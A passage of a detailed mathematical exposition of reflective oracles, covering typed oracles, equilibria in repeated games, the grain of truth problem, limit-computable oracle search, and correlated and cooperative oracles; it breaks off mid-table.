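If machines can return rock, paper or scissors, a query is the question of whether a machine M returns a symbol α with probability greater than a threshold p. If M always halts with one of the three symbols, we can apply the two-output conditions to each symbol separately, because the true probabilities add up to 1. But if M never halts, separate conditions would allow a cutoff of 0.9 for every symbol. These cutoffs add up to 2.7, so no player could draw an action with those probabilities.

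Wyeth and colleagues therefore require a cutoff q_α for each symbol α, with P(M = α) ≤ q_α and all the cutoffs adding up to 1. The oracle answers 1 to (M, α, p) if p < q_α and 0 if p > q_α. The old upper bound on each cutoff now follows from the lower bounds on the others. For example, suppose M returns rock with probability 0.3, paper with 0.2 and scissors with 0.1, and never halts with probability 0.4. The cutoffs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are allowed, but 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 are not because they add up to more than 1, although each is possible on its own.

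In the proof, the value v(M) becomes a probability distribution over the symbols, and v_α(M) is its entry for α. These distributions form a simplex with one corner for each symbol. The simplex is compact and convex, so the space of pairs (a, v) is too. The rules for the answers compare p with v_α(M), and the earlier rules for the values now apply to every entry.

The step that needs a new argument is the one that shows that each set f(a, v) is non-empty. With two outputs, we could fill in every new entry independently. Now the entries of v′(M) must add up to 1, so we have to check that the rules never force them off the simplex:

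- If M halts with the symbol α, v′(M) is the corner for α.
- If M takes a deterministic step to N, v′(M) = v(N), which is already a point of the simplex.
- If M flips a coin or calls the oracle, v′(M) is a weighted average of two points of the simplex, so it lies in the simplex by convexity.
- If M halts with anything other than a single symbol, v′(M) may be any point of the simplex.

In the third case, all the entries use the same weights, because the probability that an oracle call gives the answer 1 is the same whichever symbol M later returns.

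The rest of the proof hardly changes. We can check that the graph is closed entry by entry, and a finite sum that always equals 1 still equals 1 in the limit. In the induction on the number of steps, we only have to prove the lower bound P(M = α) ≤ v_α(M).

With infinitely many symbols, this proof would fail because the space of tables would not be compact. If the nth table puts all of M's probability on the nth symbol, each entry converges to 0 as n grows, so the entries of the limit add up to 0 instead of 1 (worked here).

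### Separate types for actions and observations

A player's machine should return an action, and a machine for the player's surroundings should return an observation. Completing both machines' output distributions over one combined alphabet could assign some of a player's probability to an observation. Using separate oracles for actions and observations isn't enough to solve this. The two oracles would also have to be consistent with each other, because machines of each kind make queries about machines of the other kind.

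Wyeth and colleagues use a single typed oracle instead. They divide the alphabet into types and give each machine a point in the simplex of every type. The symbol in a query determines which simplex is used, and the oracle treats an output of the wrong type like a failure to halt. Suppose a machine returns the action "left" with probability 0.6 and the observation "bell" with probability 0.4. Its completion in the action simplex gives "left" probability at least 0.6, and its completion in the observation simplex gives "bell" probability at least 0.4 (worked here). A product of finitely many simplices is again compact and convex, so the existence proof still works.

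### Optimal play in a long game

In each round of a long game, every player chooses an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each player sees only its own history of actions, observations and rewards. A strategy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every such history, and it is oracle-computable if a machine with the oracle can sample from it. Players maximise the expected sum of their future rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

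For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment. If oracle machines generate both the game and the other players, a machine with the oracle can estimate the environment's probabilities to any precision. It can also estimate the value of each action by working through all possible courses of play up to some round. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the rewards after the next 44 rounds carry less than 1% of the total weight, so ignoring them changes the value by less than 0.01.

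However, estimates can't show that two actions are equally good. A strategy that waits for the estimates to separate never acts if the values are equal, and one that stops at a fixed precision will sometimes choose the slightly worse action.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this in their Theorem 18 with the comparison from the one-shot game. A machine E returns action α with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2, where V is now the value of an action in the long game. The player chooses between α and β with a single query about E at threshold 1/2. If the two actions are equally good, either answer leads to an optimal action, so the player doesn't need to detect the tie.

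E can return α with exactly the right probability even though it only has estimates of that probability. It generates the binary digits of a random number r between 0 and 1 and improves its estimate until r is clearly below or above the probability. It returns α if r is below and β if r is above. The chance that r exactly equals the probability is 0, so E halts with probability 1.

In Theorem 19, the players' optimal strategies refer to one another. The proof starts with a procedure that takes programs for all the strategies, constructs the environment that player i faces, and returns an optimal strategy for i. Kleene's recursion theorem then gives a program that applies this procedure to its own text, with a version of itself in every player's position. The resulting strategies are oracle-computable, and each is a best response to the others, so they form a Nash equilibrium of the long game.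 The construction works for any game that a probabilistic machine can generate.

The equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, which means the strategies remain best responses after every history, including those that never occur in play. This rules out empty threats. For example, suppose player 1 can enter a market or stay out. Staying out pays 1/2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2. If player 1 enters, player 2 can fight, which leaves both with 0, or share the market, which pays 1 to player 1 and 1/2 to player 2. A threat to fight would support a Nash equilibrium in which player 1 stays out. But once player 1 has entered, player 2 gets 1/2 from sharing and 0 from fighting, so the oracle answers in favour of sharing, and player 1 therefore enters (worked here).

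If the players can't see all the moves, a player may observe something that the others' strategies gave probability 0. Computing the probabilities of the hidden moves that led to it would mean dividing by 0, so the optimal strategy needs an extra rule about what to believe (worked here). When all actions are public, the problem doesn't arise, because the other players' programs can be applied directly to the observed history.

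### The grain of truth problem

Theorem 19 assumes that the players know each other's programs. Without this knowledge, a player may have good reason to depart from equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give an example from rock, paper, scissors. If the opponent has usually chosen rock, a player might naturally choose paper instead of playing each action a third of the time. A better justification of equilibrium would start with players who learn from what they see.

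In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that such players do approach equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, provided their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". Each player starts with a probability distribution over the strategies the others might use, updates it by Bayes' rule, and plays a best response. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies for which these beliefs can be consistent. For a class P of strategies and a class of games, Wyeth and colleagues state two conditions. They must hold for every player, whichever game in the class is being played and whichever strategies in P the others use:

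- any event that the player believes to have probability 0 really has probability 0;
- some best response to the player's beliefs is itself in P.

The first condition makes learning possible, and the second makes it reasonable for the other players to expect strategies from P. Unknown games require a stronger version of the first condition, in which the player gives positive probability to the actual environment itself.

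Small classes can meet the conditions. In an example from Kalai and Lehrer, the game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the strategy gₜ cooperates until round t and defects afterwards. If anyone defects earlier, it defects from then on. A player who is fairly sure that the other will start to defect in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the class. But the class covers only one kind of behaviour in one known game. The strategies of a single Nash equilibrium also meet the conditions, but they form an even smaller class and leave the players nothing to learn.

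Large classes of strategies are difficult because a best response to beliefs about the whole class tends to be more complex than any of its members. If a player gives positive probability to every computable strategy, no ordinary program can compute the resulting predictions, so the best response may not be computable either. If it is added to the class, the best response to the larger class may again fall outside it, as happens with halting oracles.

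### A mixture that belongs to its own class

Oracle-computable strategies avoid this problem. Every machine has a completion, so a list of all machines is also a list of strategies, with no need to remove machines that fail to halt. The class is therefore countable, and a player can give every strategy in it a positive weight.

Theorem 20 states that the class contains a strategy ζ that dominates every strategy π in the class. This means that for each π there is a number c > 0 such that ζ gives any sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. Dominance here is about probabilities, not payoffs. A player who doesn't know an opponent's strategy can use ζ to predict the opponent's actions.

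If the weights add up to 1, ζ can be the weighted average of all the strategies. But theories of induction commonly use weights that favour short programs, and these add up to less than 1 and can only be approximated by a machine from below. Let W(h) be the sum, over all strategies π, of π's weight times the probability that π gives to the actions h. The obvious probability for the next action b is W(hb)/W(h), where hb is h followed by b. A machine can't approximate this fraction from below, because raising its estimate of W(h) makes the fraction smaller.

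Wyeth and colleagues replace the denominator with a number that a machine can estimate. By Kleene's theorem, a program Q can refer to its own completion, which we call ζ. After the actions h, Q returns b with probability

W(hb)/ζ(h),

and otherwise never halts. Q finds ζ(h) by binary search, without running itself. Completion can only increase the probability of each action, so

ζ(hb) ≥ ζ(h) · W(hb)/ζ(h) = W(hb).

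So ζ gives every sequence at least its weighted total and therefore dominates every strategy in the class. The same inequality one round earlier shows that W(h) is at most ζ(h), so Q's probabilities sum to at most 1.

With just two strategies, "always heads" with weight 1/2 and a fair coin with weight 1/4, Q returns heads in the first round with probability 5/8 and tails with probability 1/8, and never halts with probability 1/4. If the oracle assigns this last quarter to heads, ζ gives heads probability 7/8. After one heads, Q returns heads with probability (9/16)/(7/8) = 9/14 and tails with probability 1/14. Even if the oracle now assigns all the missing probability to tails, ζ gives two heads in a row probability 7/8 · 9/14 = 9/16, which equals the weighted sum of the two strategies' probabilities for that outcome (worked here).

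Dominance limits how badly ζ can predict. If c = 1/1024 for an opponent's actual strategy, that strategy never gives the observed actions more than 1,024 times the probability ζ gives them, however long the game lasts. The total log loss of ζ therefore exceeds that of the actual strategy by at most 10 bits. Since this total excess is finite, the predictions must become nearly as good as if the player knew the strategy.

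### Convergence when the game is known

By Theorem 15, the environment in which all opponents play ζ is one whose probabilities a machine with the oracle can estimate. By Theorem 18, some best response to it is oracle-computable, so both conditions for a grain of truth hold. Kalai and Lehrer's result then gives Theorem 21:

*In a computable, infinitely repeated game, let every player predict the others with ζ and play an oracle-computable best response. Then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, there is a round after which play is ε-close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.*

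In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players need a common oracle, and they have to see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. They don't need to know the others' payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

The theorem concerns equilibria of the whole repeated game. In Matching Pennies, if the players hardly value future rounds, they end up choosing each side about half the time. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between patient players, constant defection is an equilibrium, but so is cooperation backed by a threat to defect forever. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players approach.

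These players learn to randomise even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. That deterministic response need not belong to the class. The best response in Theorem 18 is oracle-computable because it uses the oracle to break ties, and the oracle may do so at random.

### Convergence when the game is unknown

If players don't know the game either, a player who always chooses the Bayesian best response may never discover a good strategy. For example, a player who believes that an unfamiliar action is probably disastrous may avoid it forever and so never learn that the belief is false. Wyeth and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which the player draws a hypothesis about the environment at random, weighted by its current probability, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, then updates the probabilities and draws again.

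The player follows each drawn hypothesis until the rewards still to come carry at most a given fraction of the weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, this takes 7 rounds for a fraction of one half and 44 rounds for a fraction of 1%. The fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so the player follows each hypothesis for longer and longer.

The hypotheses are all the environments that machines with a typed oracle can produce. They include environments that contain other players, but the player need not know that there are any. Theorem 5 gives the result for strategies that are also limit-computable, which the right choice of oracle makes possible:

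*There are limit-computable Thompson-sampling strategies such that, in any computable multi-player game and for every ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is an ε-best response tends to 1.*

The proof treats each player separately. Thompson sampling becomes nearly optimal on average in every environment in the class. A player's actual environment is in the class because the opponents' strategies are also oracle-computable. If every player's strategy is close to a best response, the players are close to equilibrium.

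Here the weights of the hypotheses must add up to 1, or the player might fail to draw a hypothesis. The trick with Q doesn't help, because it completes only the predictions. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues don't know whether the completed weights would add up to 1.

In 2016, Leike and colleagues proved convergence for unknown games and suggested that reflective oracles could also meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Leike and colleagues did not construct the class of strategies or prove that the conditions could be met. In the online post *new paper on reflective oracles and grain of truth problem*, Wyeth describes the newer paper as effectively the journal version of the 2016 paper, though no journal had published it yet.

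### Two impossibility results

Earlier theorems had suggested that no rich class could contain a grain of truth. John Nachbar (1997, 2005) considered repeated games such as Matching Pennies, where it is an advantage to know the other player's action. He showed that no class of strategies meets all of the following conditions:

- the players learn to predict each other;
- the class stays the same under simple changes, such as renaming the actions;
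- for some ε > 0, every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class that only takes actions to which the random strategy gives probability above ε;
- each player always has an approximate best response in the class.

The oracle-computable strategies fail the third condition, which Nachbar calls purity. For a game with actions 0 and 1, they include a strategy that in round t asks the oracle whether the tth machine in the list would play 1 with probability above 1/2, then plays 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the tth machine is deterministic, this strategy is certain to differ from it in round t, so every deterministic strategy in the class eventually takes an action that this one would never take in that round. The strategy itself is also in the list, and in the round matching its position it plays each action with probability 1/2, as a liar machine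 does.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) added to each payoff a small random number drawn from a continuous distribution. In Matching Pennies, rational players randomise only if both actions have the same value, which has probability 0 with these random payoffs. The players therefore act deterministically, so they can't both predict each other correctly while playing to win.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties, because the mixture includes machines that may not halt. Suppose the machines that halt contribute 0.41 to a player's probability of heads and 0.45 to the probability of tails. The oracle can then assign 0.09 of the remaining 0.14 to heads and 0.05 to tails, which makes both probabilities 0.5 (calculated for this report).

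The first reply is that the convergence theorem covers only computable payoffs. There are countably many of these, so a continuous distribution gives them total probability 0. Foster and Young's conclusion can therefore hold for almost all real payoffs without contradicting Theorem 21, which holds for all computable ones.

### Predicting sequences from partial rules

Kusum applies the same construction to predicting bits, with a predictor ξ that dominates all the completed machines. She mainly asks whether ξ can learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the one before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn such a rule. They used its predictions to choose the odd bits so that, infinitely often, it gives the correct even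 bit a probability well below 1.

The predictor ξ succeeds because the class contains a hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and gives the same probabilities as ξ everywhere else. This hypothesis is oracle-computable, so ξ dominates it, and the hypothesis's total advantage over ξ is finite. The two differ only on the bits that the rule predicts, so ξ's probability for the correct bit must tend to 1 on those bits, whatever produces the others.

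Kusum extends this to rules that give a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8". Let dₜ be the distance from ξ's forecast in round t to the permitted range, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the rule. Then for any source that obeys the rule, the expected sum of all the dₜ² is at most

(K + C)(ln 2)/2,

where the constant C doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C = 100, the sum is at most about 35, and the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

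She also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. For example, if there are enough bits for which ξ forecasts a 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.7, the share of 1s among them eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range. Forecasts near the ends of the range count for less. If the forecasts in this range stayed too low, a hypothesis that raised them slightly would gain an unlimited advantage over ξ, which dominance rules out.

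A predictor can dominate a hypothesis without its forecasts being enough to compute that hypothesis. Kusum constructs a modified predictor whose forecasts are always enough. It stores the probabilities of all the hypotheses in its forecasts after special histories, which consist of some number of 1s followed by a 0. A stored probability p becomes the forecast (1 + p)/3, from which one can recover p. No sequence starts with more than one special history, so the change affects at most one forecast along any sequence and lowers the probability of a string by at most a factor of 3. Whether the original ξ has this property is an open question.

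### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and colleagues also use ζ for an agent that doesn't know its own future strategy. Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It chooses the action that would be best if its later actions followed ζ's predictions, instead of planning ahead. Catt and colleagues' convergence results assume that the agent's strategy belongs to the class that ζ covers. They didn't construct a class for which this is true, but the class of oracle-computable strategies is one.

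In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, each agent predicts its actions and observations together, as parts of one universe. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. Copies of such an agent can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas the agents in the 2015 paper defect. If their beliefs contain a grain of truth, the agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is approximately a best response to its beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents.

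The paper also introduces a different kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture of all universes. Given a history h, a bit b and a probability p, it answers whether the mixture gives b a probability above p of being the next bit after h. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random only in a tie. But it doesn't complete the machines, so the mixture contains no arbitrary probabilities for those that fail to halt.

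To prove that such an oracle exists, the paper requires each machine to work out, before each output bit and without the oracle, a limit on the number of calls it will make for that bit. This excludes machines like G, which repeats a query until the answer is 1 and whose true output probability jumps. It also limits an agent to planning a fixed number of steps ahead, whereas an agent with an ordinary reflective oracle can plan over an infinite future.

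## Which fixed point, and whether it can be computed

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't single one out or give a procedure for finding one. There are many reflective oracles, and if there were only one, an ordinary program could compute it.

### Many oracles and no averages

The agreeing machine, which returns the oracle's answer about itself, has the solutions 0, 1/2 and 1. Averaging the answer tables of two reflective oracles, one that uses 0 and one that uses 1/2, gives 1/4 for the machine's query about itself, which is not a solution. So the set of reflective oracles is not convex.

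The set of fixed points need not be convex, because Kakutani's theorem only requires each set f(a, v) to be convex, and different fixed points can belong to different sets.

There are at least as many reflective oracles as infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. The agreeing machine has infinitely many versions, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, which differ only in an unused line of code. Each version asks the oracle only about itself, so the oracle can answer each query separately. For any infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, some reflective oracle answers the query about Aₙ with the nth bit.

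One of these sequences records which ordinary programs halt. With an oracle that follows this sequence, a machine can solve the halting problem by asking about A₁, A₂ and so on. This is consistent with the theorem that no machine can decide halting with every reflective oracle, because with a different oracle the same machine would read a different sequence. (Both examples are worked here.)

Wyeth and colleagues give the general principle behind such constructions. Suppose the machines in a set S query the oracle only about machines in S, and the answers about S are chosen to meet the reflection conditions. The second part of the existence theorem then fills in all the other answers. This doesn't change any answer that the machines in S receive, so the chosen answers remain correct and the whole oracle is reflective. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to extending a linearly independent set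 of vectors to a basis.

Machines that never halt leave the most freedom in choosing the oracle. This is why every probability distribution over infinite bit sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them. For a given distribution, let Z be a program that loops forever on every input and never calls the oracle, so that any completion of Z is allowed. We set the cutoff for Z on each finite string h to the probability that the next bit after h is 1, and then extend the oracle to all other machines.

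### A search that converges to an oracle

Some of these oracles are far from computable, but Leike and colleagues proved in 2016 that at least one is limit-computable. This means that a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's answer probabilities, although one generally can't tell how good the current guess is. They compare such a program to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever one stops it. Wyeth and colleagues call the result surprising because the fixed-point proof had suggested that the completed probabilities might not even be definable in the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard classification of how far a problem is from being computable.

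The search works with finite pieces of an oracle. List all queries in a fixed order. A k-partial oracle assigns to each of the first k queries a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ between 0 and 1. There are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ of these, which is 3 for k = 1, 25 for k = 2, and about 10³⁰ for k = 10. (Both papers say there are two for k = 1, but the possible values are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slip is harmless.)

To test a k-partial oracle, the program runs each machine from the first k queries for at most k steps. If a machine calls the oracle on a query with value x, it receives 1 with probability x − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − x − 2⁻ᵏ, with negative numbers replaced by 0. Otherwise the run ends without output, as it does if the machine calls the oracle on a later query or runs out of steps. There are finitely many possible runs, so the program can calculate the exact probabilities that each machine returns 1 and that it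 returns 0. The partial oracle passes if these probabilities don't already violate a reflection condition. That is, for each of the first k queries (M, p), the oracle's value must be 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability above 1 − p.

A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if none of the old values changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is one step on the new grid. All later changes to a value then add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ, the margin the test subtracts, so the calculated probabilities are lower bounds that can only rise as the search continues. The 2016 paper defines the margin as 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, but its proof that the bounds rise requires 2⁻ᵏ, which Wyeth and colleagues use.

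The search starts with a 1-partial oracle that passes the test, looks for an extension that also passes, and continues from there. If none of the finitely many extensions passes, it backtracks to the previous level and tries the next candidate.

For the liar machine at threshold 1/2, once k is large enough for the machine to finish, the test calculates that it returns 1 with probability 1 − x − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability x − 2⁻ᵏ. The test therefore rejects every x that is more than 2⁻ᵏ away from 1/2. If the machine finishes within three steps, the values that pass at k = 3 are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8. If the search picks 3/8, the only value it can use at the next level is 7/16, then 15/32, and so on towards 1/2.

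Other queries force the search to backtrack. Let S be a machine that returns 1 on its 1,000th step, and suppose (S, 1/2) is the third query in the list. The test has no objection to any value for this query until k = 1,000. If the search has been using 0, it then finds that the value must be 1. Small changes can't repair this, because a value below 1 at level j is at most 1 − 2⁻ʲ, and the changes up to any later level add up to less than 2⁻ʲ. The search has to go all the way back to level 3, where the query first received a value, after exhausting everything in between. (Both examples are worked here.)

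### Where the search needs the fixed-point theorem

The search would fail if it exhausted every branch and stopped. Leike and colleagues use the existence theorem to rule this out. Take any reflective oracle O, and for each k, round its answer probabilities for the first k queries to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. Each rounded table extends the previous one and passes the test. Because of the margins, the machines in the test return 0 and 1 no more often than they do when they run with O. So whenever the test requires the value 0 or 1, O gives that answer with certainty, and rounding leaves the value unchanged. The rounded tables therefore form an infinite branch, which the search can't exhaust.

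Only the search in this proof is constructive. The infinite branch comes from an oracle whose existence Leike and colleagues take from the 2015 paper, though they call the whole argument a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist.

Each level has only finitely many partial oracles, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often, and its choice there eventually stops changing. These final choices form an infinite branch whose values converge. If M returns 1 with probability above p when run with the limit oracle, the lower bounds rise to this probability. From some level onwards they are therefore above p and the test requires the value 1, so the limit is also 1. The argument for the output 0 is the same.

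This version of the search may end with an oracle that has no single cutoff for a machine that doesn't halt. Wyeth and colleagues add conditions to the test that produce a cutoff and allow more than two outputs. For each machine and symbol, the values may not increase as the threshold rises, and at most one of them may lie strictly between 0 and 1. For each machine, the highest thresholds so far with the value 1, one for each symbol, must add up to at most 1, and the lowest thresholds with the value 0 must add up to at least 1.

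For example, suppose the highest thresholds with the value 1 are 0.4 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors, and the lowest with the value 0 are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. The sums are 0.8 and 1.3, so the table passes. As the search covers more thresholds, both sums approach the sum of the cutoffs, which must therefore be 1.

### Why no stage is final

The search never needs to revisit a branch it has abandoned, because it has checked every extension of that branch. But it has no proof that its current branch is infinite, because a program that is still running might eventually return an output that rules the branch out.

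No cleverer test could reliably certify the current answers, even to within 1/3. An ordinary program could wait for the certified answer about itself at threshold 1/2 and then do the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction as in the proof that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. So the certificate for this program never arrives, and the program runs forever. (The adaptation to certificates is worked here.)

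A program with a halting oracle for ordinary programs does not need to backtrack. It can use the halting oracle to check whether an exhaustive search of a partial oracle's extensions would ever end, and so avoid every dead branch.

*Resource limited reflective oracles* calls its time-limited oracles explicitly computable. With a fixed time limit, only finitely many queries matter, and no machine can produce an unexpected output later.

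The impossibility of certifying answers also implies that there is more than one reflective oracle. If there were only one, a program could find its answer to any query by elimination. The program would divide the interval from 0 to 1 into short overlapping pieces and, for each piece, search for a reflective oracle whose answer to the query lies in it. Every search without a solution would eventually run out of branches, which would rule out its piece. Once only neighbouring pieces were left, they would give the answer approximately, and shorter pieces would give it to any precision required. The oracle would then be computable, which is impossible.

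The same method answers a question that Wyeth and colleagues leave open. They show that if an ordinary program can estimate a distribution to any precision, then some machine can sample from it with any reflective oracle. They ask whether any other distributions have this property. None do. Let μ be a distribution that no ordinary program can estimate. Go through the oracle machines one at a time, and at each stage keep a non-empty closed set of reflective oracles that a program could search by elimination. If every oracle in the set gave the next machine the completion μ, a program could estimate μ, contrary to assumption. So for some string, some oracle in the set makes the machine's completed probability differ from that of μ. Choose a rational number strictly between the two probabilities, and keep only the oracles that put the machine's probability on the same side of it as this one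 does, or exactly on it. By compactness, at least one oracle survives every stage, and no machine can use it to sample from μ. (This argument and the previous one are worked here.)

### Oracles with correlated answers

The set of solutions becomes convex if the oracle's answers can be correlated. As in the version from the Stanford workshop, every machine consults the same deterministic oracle, drawn from a distribution D. But the condition is stricter than in that version, because each answer must be right conditional on the oracle giving it.

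Take a finite set of machines that always halt. An oracle O assigns an answer O(M) to each machine M. The machine's only job is to write down the question that O(M) answers. For each possible answer i from a finite list, it specifies a function qᵢ of the oracle's answers to the other machines. An answer i is correct under a distribution if no other answer has a higher expected value. The distribution D is reflective if it meets the following condition for every machine M and every answer i that M receives with positive probability:

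*i is correct under D conditional on O(M) = i.*

The functions may not depend on O(M) itself. Otherwise, a machine with two possible answers could query the oracle for the one it is less likely to receive. Once we condition on an answer, that answer has probability 1, so the other one would have been correct. Randomising doesn't help, so this kind of oracle can't handle the liar machine. Machines may still query the oracle about each other in a circle.

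To prove that a reflective distribution exists, we first look for one with independent answers. It is described by a table s that gives each machine a probability distribution over its possible answers. Let f(s) be the set of all tables that give positive probability only to answers that are correct under s. It meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem:

- It is non-empty, because at least one of finitely many answers has the highest expected value.
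- It is convex, because any mixture of correct answers is allowed.
- Its graph is closed by Berge's maximum theorem. Under this theorem, the set of points that maximise a continuous function over a fixed compact set is upper hemicontinuous in the function's parameters. So if an answer is among the best for every table in a convergent sequence, it is also among the best for the limit.

There are only finitely many probabilities, so Kakutani's original theorem gives a fixed point. At the fixed point, every answer that a machine might receive is correct under s. M's question depends only on the answers other than O(M), and since the answers are independent, learning O(M) does not change the distribution of the others. Each answer therefore remains correct conditional on being given.

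The set of reflective distributions is convex. To see this, let D₀ and D₁ be any two reflective distributions, and choose between them with a coin of any bias before drawing the oracle. Suppose M can receive the answer i. If only one of the two distributions can give this answer, the oracle must have been drawn from that distribution, under which i is correct. If both can give it, the conditional distribution given i is a weighted average of the corresponding conditional distributions of D₀ and D₁. Answer i has at least as high an expected value as any alternative under both, and therefore under their average. The mixture is therefore reflective.

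Choosing between solutions at random differs from averaging their answer tables. Suppose two machines each query the oracle about the other's answer. "Both 0" and "both 1" are solutions. If we toss a fair coin to choose between them, each machine receives 1 half the time, and the two answers always match. If we average the answer tables instead, each machine still receives 1 half the time, but the answers are independent and match only half the time.

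### Comparison with correlated equilibrium

Suppose a mediator draws a list of actions, one for each player, from a probability distribution and privately tells each player which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by doing something else, given what the mediator has told them. If each machine queries for the action that maximises one player's utility, the answer it receives serves as the mediator's recommendation, and the reflective distributions are exactly the correlated equilibria of the game. Ordinary reflective oracles similarly correspond to Nash equilibria.

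In Matching Pennies, the stricter condition excludes the correlated solution from the Stanford workshop, in which the players always match. Write p₁₀ for the probability that player 1 is told to play 1 and player 2 is told to play 0, and so on. Player 1 wants to match, so p₁₁ ≥ p₁₀ and p₀₀ ≥ p₀₁. Player 2 wants to differ, so p₁₀ ≥ p₀₀ and p₀₁ ≥ p₁₁. Together,

p₁₁ ≥ p₁₀ ≥ p₀₀ ≥ p₀₁ ≥ p₁₁,

so all four probabilities equal 1/4. The only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, with two independent fair coins (worked here).

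Correlated solutions are also easier to compute. If we multiply the requirement that answer i be at least as good as answer j by the probability of answer i, it becomes a linear inequality in the probabilities that make up D, so linear programming can find a solution when the number of machines is small. With two answers per machine, D has 1,024 probabilities for ten machines and about 10¹⁵ for 50. For games, polynomial-time algorithms can find approximate correlated equilibria. It is a conjecture that approximate reflective distributions over finite sets of queries can be found equally fast.

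### When the queries depend on a parameter

Convexity also makes the solutions behave better when the machines change. Consider a variant of the agreeing machine with a parameter b between −1 and 1, and allow coins of any real bias. With probability |b|, the machine ignores the oracle and returns 1 if b is positive or 0 if b is negative. Otherwise, it asks about itself at threshold 1/2 and returns the answer. The consistent answer probabilities are as follows (worked here):

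| Parameter b | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Below −1/2 | 0 |
| From −1/2 to 1/2 | 0, 1 and a middle value that falls from 1 to 0 as b rises |
| Above 1/2 | 1 |

A rule that picks one solution for each b must start at 0 and end at 1, so it jumps somewhere. Picking a convex set of solutions for each b doesn't avoid the jump, because the solutions are separate points and a convex set can contain only one of them. Ordinary reflective oracles therefore can't be assigned to machines continuously, or even by a correspondence that meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

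Correlated distributions don't have this problem. Let the functions qᵢ depend continuously on a list of parameters θ, and assign to each θ the set of distributions that are reflective for θ. We already know that this set is non-empty and convex. To check that the graph is closed, suppose that θₙ converges to θ and Dₙ converges to D, where each Dₙ is reflective for θₙ. If M receives the answer i with positive probability under D, then the probability of that answer under Dₙ stays above a fixed positive number for all large enough n, so the distributions conditional on it also converge. For each of these n, answer i is at least as good as every alternative, and this inequality still holds in the limit, so D is reflective for θ.

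If the single machine in the example is replaced with two machines that copy each other with the same bias b, then every mixture of "both 0" and "both 1" is reflective for b between −1/2 and 1/2. These mixtures connect the solution for low b to the solution for high b (calculated for this report).

This could help agents reason about how their own policies affect the equilibrium. If the parameters describe the policies, the set of possible equilibria is a correspondence, and one can apply Kakutani's theorem to it again. For ordinary oracles, a small change of policy can make the equilibrium jump.

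### Choosing an oracle for cooperation

If several oracles are consistent, we would like to choose one that is good for the players. *cooperative oracles introduction* describes a cooperative oracle as a reflective oracle whose outputs are, roughly, Pareto optimal for the machines involved. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. This requirement only helps to choose between fixed points, so every machine still follows its program and the oracle must still answer correctly about it.

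Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with the same probability as the other. Any shared probability is then a fixed point, and a cooperative oracle selects the one where both players cooperate with probability 1. It can't select cooperation for the agents in the 2015 paper, because mutual defection is their only fixed point.

A third party who wants the players to defect would be worse off if they cooperated, so ordinary Pareto optimality would also allow mutual defection. To avoid this, *cooperative oracles introduction* uses a stratified version of Pareto optimality, which ignores the third party because neither player's program refers to it. *Distributed Cooperation*, a related post, claims that there is also a procedure for reaching a Pareto-optimal equilibrium. The post credits the result to others at MIRI and extends it from two players with two moves to larger games.

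One way to construct a cooperative oracle is to first choose a good equilibrium among the players' strategies, then look for an oracle that makes the players play it. Kakutani's theorem applies to the strategies if each player has a convex set of acceptable responses to the others. If every strategy depends continuously on the others' probabilities, each equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. But best responses in Matching Pennies jump when the opponent's probability of heads passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mixture is acceptable, and the choice of oracle presumably determines which one the player uses.

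The responses that different oracles produce need not form a convex set, however. Let player A toss a fair coin. Player B asks the oracle about A at threshold 1/2, which is a tie, so the oracle may answer 1 with any probability x. If the answer is 0, B plays move 3. If it is 1, B asks again, and plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 and move 2 if it is 0. The probabilities of the three moves are x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x:

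| Response | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
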